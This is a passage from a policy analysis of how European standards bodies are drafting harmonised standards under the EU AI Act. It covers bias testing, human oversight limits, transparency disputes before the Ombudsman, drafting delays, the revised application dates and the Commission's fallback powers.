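A possible compromise is for standards to prescribe measurement and documentation while the law sets the limits. In the earlier CV-screening example, a standard could require the provider to report selection rates for men and women, the share of qualified applicants selected in each group, and the sample sizes. A court would then decide under equality law whether a gap is unlawful, with better evidence than it would otherwise have. Following the standard would not protect the provider against a discrimination claim, because the presumption of conformity covers only the requirements of the AI Act.

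The compromise is weaker where the choice of measure already settles the question. In the CV-screening example, a standard that required only selection rates would not distinguish a tool that finds qualified men and women equally often from one that misses far more qualified women, because the same rates fitted both. If the standard required only the share of qualified applicants selected, the first tool would show no disparity, although it selects women at two-thirds the rate of men. The standard's writers can avoid much of this by requiring several measures, but they must still choose which groups to compare. A definition can also settle such a question before anyone measures bias, as in the scope of prEN 18283, which refers to bias "unwanted" by the provider and deployer.

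Limits are harder to set for human oversight than for discrimination, which equality law already restricts independently of the AI Act. No comparable law sets how many seconds a person needs to stop a system, or how many wrong outputs a reviewer may approve before oversight counts as ineffective. Data protection law restricts some fully automated decisions about people, but it does not set such figures either. If Part 3 includes a pass mark for its test of automation bias, that mark will in practice become the limit; otherwise, each provider will choose its own.

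The Commission's criteria make this difficult to avoid. Under its checklist for harmonised standards, drafters must not interpret legal requirements, but they must also leave no room for arbitrary choices. A precise pass mark for oversight would come close to interpreting the word "effectively", and omitting one would leave room for arbitrary choices. The compromise therefore suits logging and documentation well and bias testing reasonably well. Someone has to set the limits for oversight, where the case for a public body doing so is much stronger.

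### Two court rulings and the question of access

The Court of Justice of the EU has twice ruled on the legal status of harmonised standards. *James Elliott Construction* (2016) began when an Irish builder sued its supplier over crushed stone that had damaged a building. The Court held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law once its reference appears in the Official Journal, even though private organisations write it, and that the Court could therefore interpret the standard. It also pointed to the Commission's duty to monitor the standards bodies' work in detail and to check that the final drafts comply.

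In *Public.Resource.Org* (March 2024), two non-profit organisations challenged the Commission's refusal to give them copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Court ruled against the Commission, holding that because such standards form part of EU law, the public interest in disclosing them overrides the commercial interest in selling them.

The Commission reads the second ruling narrowly. In its view, a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Commission cites it, so the public has no right of free access to drafts or to adopted standards that have not yet been cited. The Commission also says it must refuse requests for agendas, minutes and experts' contributions, because releasing them would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests.

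The Commission's position on drafts follows the Court's reasoning closely, since the ruling rests on the legal effects of a cited standard. Its position on the other documents is weaker. The Court took no position on whether a public interest might also require disclosure of agendas, minutes and lists of participants, as Anjinho noted in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of April 2026.

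Free access to a standard begins when the text is final and legally effective. Before then, outsiders can influence it mainly through the public enquiry, which takes place after the working group has made most of its choices.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory took its concerns to the Ombudsman in July 2025, in case 1974/2025/MIK. In May it had asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and the minutes of WG 2. The Commission answered that request on 28 August, after the complaint, and said that it held no document showing affiliations and did not receive minutes directly. The complaint called on the Commission to:

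- publish the affiliations of the experts who develop harmonised standards;
- ensure that consultants declare their interests and name the clients they represent;
- make minutes and working documents public;
- improve the balance of interests in standard-setting.

These demands resemble the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, which advise it on legislation. Anjinho opened the inquiry on 26 September. She asked the Commission, among other things, to explain an earlier statement that it was not responsible for the content of standards or how standards bodies produce them. She found that statement hard to reconcile with the Court's case law.

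In its reply of 12 February 2026, the Commission put more emphasis on its own responsibility. It accepted a "central role" before, during and after the drafting, and reported that seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21. It still treated technical content as a matter for the standards organisations. It rejected the expert-group rules because they require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude employees of companies that sell AI. That is a fair objection to banning conflicts of interest but not to requiring their disclosure, since a Microsoft employee could declare the connection and stay. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model.

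CEN-CENELEC's confidentiality rules also make voluntary openness difficult. Working documents must stay within the organisations cooperating in the work. The code of conduct also bars experts from revealing another participant's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes. Some Commission officials can log in to JTC 21's folders, but the Commission says CEN-CENELEC holds the documents. In her April letter, Anjinho praised the Commission's cooperation and asked for a meeting to discuss what legal means it had to require more transparency and how it would handle requests for these documents.

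Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's summary of the decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed standards meaningfully before approving them, and was working to increase civil society participation. On transparency, she encouraged the Commission to use its means to make the standards bodies more open and added a series of suggestions, which the summary does not list.

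The decision thus supported Corporate Europe Observatory on transparency but not on accountability. It does not oblige anyone to publish a list of members. The Ombudsman's suggestions are not binding, and her office supervises EU institutions, so it cannot instruct CEN or CENELEC. The Commission has more leverage, because it writes the standardisation requests and funds part of the system. Its current request already requires the two organisations to report every six months on how they have helped small firms and societal groups take part.

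Lasting changes would probably need new legislation. By December 2025 the Commission was considering stronger voting rights for societal groups, minimum participation for them in committees with EU funding, and more transparency about everyone involved. KAN welcomed all three ideas. On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a replacement for the 2012 regulation. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) describes the proposal's aims as faster standards and wider participation for smaller firms. Parliament and the member states must still agree on it, and the current request for AI standards expires in February 2027. WG 4 will therefore probably finish most of its requested work under the existing rules.

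## Commission review, delays and the fallback if standards are missing

### How the Commission judges a draft

Seven Commission officials are registered as observers in JTC 21. Five work in the AI Office unit that handles regulation and compliance. The other two, who are less active, cover cybersecurity and the coordination of digital standards. The Commission hopes that having observers there will expose problems while the experts can still fix them. It told the Ombudsman that when it relied on outside consultants to assess standards, faults often emerged so late that it had to reject a text or send it back for revision.

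For the AI Act, the Commission assesses the standards itself, with support from its science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC). It still uses the consultants' checklist, whose criteria it agreed with CEN-CENELEC. Under these criteria, a standard may not contain legal interpretation or arbitrary choices. It should be coherent with EU law and include reproducible tests that objectively verify compliance. Its requirements should also concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. A clause requiring a system to flag uncertain outputs would meet this last criterion, but one requiring the provider to employ an oversight specialist would not.

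In February 2025, about a dozen officials from the Commission's digital department and the JRC reviewed all the drafts against this checklist. They found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The Commission did not say which drafts had which faults. WG 4's framework was then a single text on five subjects that referred readers to several other standards, so it was open to all three criticisms. By May, WG 4 had begun to split it. The timing suggests a connection, but no public document confirms one.

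The level of detail is probably the hardest of these faults to correct. JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from October 2024, warns against two opposite mistakes. A document that offers only guidance cannot support a presumption of conformity, while a long list of abstract requirements would burden providers without telling them what to do. Nor can a general standard set one accuracy threshold for every system from exam marking to border control. The JRC therefore wants standards to specify how a provider chooses a measure, tests it and documents that the choice was appropriate. For WG 4's five subjects, it expects:

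- **Logging:** a minimum set of data, such as timestamps, versions and user actions, and rules for drawing up and testing a logging plan.
- **Transparency:** a defined scope and structure for the information that deployers receive, possibly based on the ISO/IEC taxonomy.
- **Human oversight:** rules for selecting measures and for testing, with real people where necessary, whether they reduce risk.
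- **Accuracy:** criteria for choosing metrics and thresholds, and evidence that they suit the system.
- **Robustness:** criteria for choosing protective measures, and the conditions under which to test them.

The public outlines of Parts 1 and 3 follow this approach, with a procedure for identifying the events to log and a test for automation bias.

### Why existing frameworks did not suffice

According to the JRC, existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas the AI Act protects individuals. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17 on similar grounds, although it accepts in its *General FAQ* that the standard helps a company set up an AI management system.

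Suppose a company that sells a CV-screening tool finds that the tool misses many qualified women. If few customers would notice, the commercial risk is small, and a company that judges risk against its own objectives might give the problem low priority. Under the AI Act, the harm to the rejected women counts regardless of the commercial risk.

Another widely used document is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. It groups good practice under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

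| | EN 18229 drafts | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | The high-risk AI system | The organisation's management system | The organisation's handling of AI risks |
| Whose risk counts | People's health, safety and fundamental rights | Mainly the organisation's objectives, with an assessment of effects on people | People, organisations and ecosystems |
| Testability | Verifiable criteria required, but the public cannot yet see them | Auditors can certify the organisation, not the performance of a system | Lists desired outcomes, without pass marks or certification |
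| Legal effect under the AI Act | Presumption of conformity once cited | None | None |

The NIST framework is closer to the Act than ISO/IEC 42001 in whose risks it considers, but it lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. ISO/IEC 42001 is easier to audit, but an auditor checks only whether the company runs its processes properly. A provider could follow both and still not know whether its logs or its stop button satisfy the Act. The provider could still reuse much of the documentation, such as its list of known risks, when it applies the European standards.

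### Missed deadlines and attempts to catch up

CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025. They also missed the revised deadline of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated 21 October 2026). Danish Standards gave a date of August 2026, but only the quality management standard, EN 18286, was finished by then.

The Commission and its Joint Research Centre (JRC) attribute the delays mainly to the committee. In 2024 the JRC reported that experts had struggled to agree on new work items and their scope, which tested "the limits of decision-making processes". In February 2026 the Commission said it was concerned about the delay and had urged CEN and CENELEC to resolve the challenges within JTC 21.

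The EU institutions also contributed to the delays. JTC 21 received its first request more than a year before the Act had a final text, and the Commission did not replace it until June 2025. WG 2 also had to write a new quality management standard because the Commission considered ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable. That decision was well founded, but the JRC acknowledged that drafting a standard from scratch by consensus takes time. The Commission has since given CEN-CENELEC several grants for the AI standards.

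In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC responded by adopting exceptional measures to shorten the procedure, with the aim of delivering the standards by the last quarter of 2026. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of the announcement, a draft that passes its enquiry vote can be published without the usual formal vote. Prickett's *First standard for EU AI Act targets quality management regime* dates the announcement to 30 October.

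The shortcut removes the Annex III organisations' last opportunity to comment, and it helps only drafts that pass the enquiry. EN 18286 failed its enquiry vote in January 2026 and still needed a formal vote, which closed on 11 June according to iTeh Standards. The target has also slipped for WG 4. By early December, no catalogue listed any part of EN 18229 as adopted.

### New dates that no longer depend on standards

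The delay led to changes in the AI Act. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission (2025) proposed a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under the proposal, the duties for high-risk systems would have begun six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that adequate standards or other support were available. Without that confirmation, they would have begun on fixed final dates.

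Parliament and the Council removed the link to standards and kept the final dates. The adopted law, European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dates from 8 July and entered into force on 27 July. It sets these dates in Article 113 of the Act:

| High-risk systems | Previous date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the AI Act's Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
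| AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amending law attributes the postponement partly to late standards and late national authorities. Under its preamble, the Commission should have support for providers ready "in due time", but the dates apply even if it doesn't. If the robustness standard is missing on 2 December 2027, a company selling a recruitment tool will still have to make the tool robust. Under the original proposal, slow drafting could have postponed protection for job applicants until the final date. Now, if standards are late, providers will have to find their own way to comply.

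Some manufacturers would lose both the presumption of conformity and the option to assess their own products. Certain product laws allow self-assessment if the manufacturer has applied harmonised standards. When the product contains high-risk AI, cited standards or common specifications must also cover all of the Act's technical requirements for the system. One missing part of EN 18229 could therefore force a manufacturer to pay for an outside assessment.

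The Act will apply to systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly after it. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption also covers new units of the same type and model, so a provider could start selling a CV-screening tool in November 2027 and continue to sell the same design without following any standard. The exemption will be less useful for software that changes often, because a significant redesign ends it.

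The omnibus also gives WG 4's standards new uses. It moves AI in machinery from the Act's own technical requirements to the EU's machinery regulation. Until machinery standards on AI exist, machines that comply with the relevant AI Act standards will have a presumption of conformity under that regulation. The Commission must request further documents to help companies comply with the AI Act and product safety law together, and according to the preamble, these should build on the cited standards.

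### The first citation

EN 18286 became the first standard with legal effect under the AI Act on 14 October 2026, when the Official Journal published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives this date, and 12 July for the standard's adoption. The Commission announced the standard's citation on 19 October, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es. The European Parliament's briefing, updated on 21 October, listed all the other requested standards as still under development.

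The WG 2 standard contains requirements and guidance for the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI systems in any sector (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). The consumer organisation ANEC, whose experts helped write the standard, expects stronger safeguards against "unsafe, unfair or misleading AI", according to its statement in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

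The citation of EN 18286 is encouraging for WG 4 on procedure. The draft failed its enquiry vote but gained legal effect nine months later, and the Commission cited the standard only three months after adoption. The citation is a weaker guide to how the Commission will judge content. EN 18286 covers how a company organises its work, as Article 17 requires, so the checklist's preference for requirements on the product is unlikely to have applied in the usual way. WG 4's parts cover the system itself, and the Commission has not yet cited a standard of that kind under the Act.

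The timing of EN 18286 also allows a rough forecast. It took about eight and a half months from the opening of the enquiry, in late October 2025, to adoption, and about eleven and a half months to citation. The same pace would give these dates:

| Part of EN 18229 | Enquiry opened | Adoption | Citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Logging | Late May 2026 | February 2027 | May 2027 |
| 3. Human oversight | About the end of July 2026 | April 2027 | July 2027 |
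| 2. Transparency | Expected around January 2027 | About September 2027 | About December 2027 |

These dates could move forward if the enquiry vote succeeds, or back if it draws many comments. At this pace, Parts 4 and 5, on accuracy and robustness, would have to enter the enquiry by mid-December 2026 to be sure of citation before 2 December 2027. That looks unlikely, since DIN began its projects for them only in August.

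An earlier obstacle is that the standardisation request expires on 28 February 2027. On this forecast, Part 1 would narrowly meet that deadline and Part 3 would miss it. The Commission will probably have to extend or replace the request before WG 4 finishes in order to have a legal basis for accepting the later parts.

### If the standards do not arrive

Article 41 allows the Commission to write common specifications, its own technical rules, in place of missing or inadequate standards. It must first have requested a standard, and at least one of the following must be true:

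- no European standards organisation accepted the request;
- the standard did not arrive by the deadline;
- the standard does not sufficiently address fundamental rights;
- the standard does not comply with the request.

The Commission must also not have cited a standard for the requirement, and must not expect to cite one within a reasonable period.

The missed deadline already meets one of the four conditions for all of WG 4's requested subjects. It is less clear whether citation is too far off. The Commission could reasonably expect to cite standards on logging and human oversight in 2027, so the case for adopting common specifications is stronger for accuracy and robustness. Under the Act's preamble (Springlex, 2024, an unofficial online edition), the Commission should also consider, before turning to common specifications, whether technical complexity caused a delay.

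The condition on fundamental rights lets the Commission act on some of the critics' objections. It could, for example, adopt common specifications if the final bias standard covered only bias that the provider or deployer did not intend. It could also use them to set limits for human oversight. Common specifications would carry the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard, but they would put more pressure on providers to follow them, because a provider that chose another method would have to justify that its solution was at least equivalent.

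The Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans to use this power to adopt common specifications, because standards better reflect the state of the art and a consensus of industry and society. It said it could instead issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards failed its assessment. The omnibus left Article 41 unchanged but added a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on combining the AI Act's requirements with those of product safety law.

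Guidance is quicker to produce but gives providers less protection. When a provider follows a cited standard, the authorities must prove that its system does not comply. Guidance does not shift the burden of proof. It could explain how the Commission understands "effective" oversight, for example, but the provider would still have to show that its own measures achieve it.

Parliament and the member states can take up the European Ombudsman's request for more transparency, made in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), when they negotiate the Commission's October 2026 proposal to reform standard-setting. Even if they agreed as quickly as they did on the AI omnibus, which took less than eight months, they would not adopt the new rules until late May 2027.
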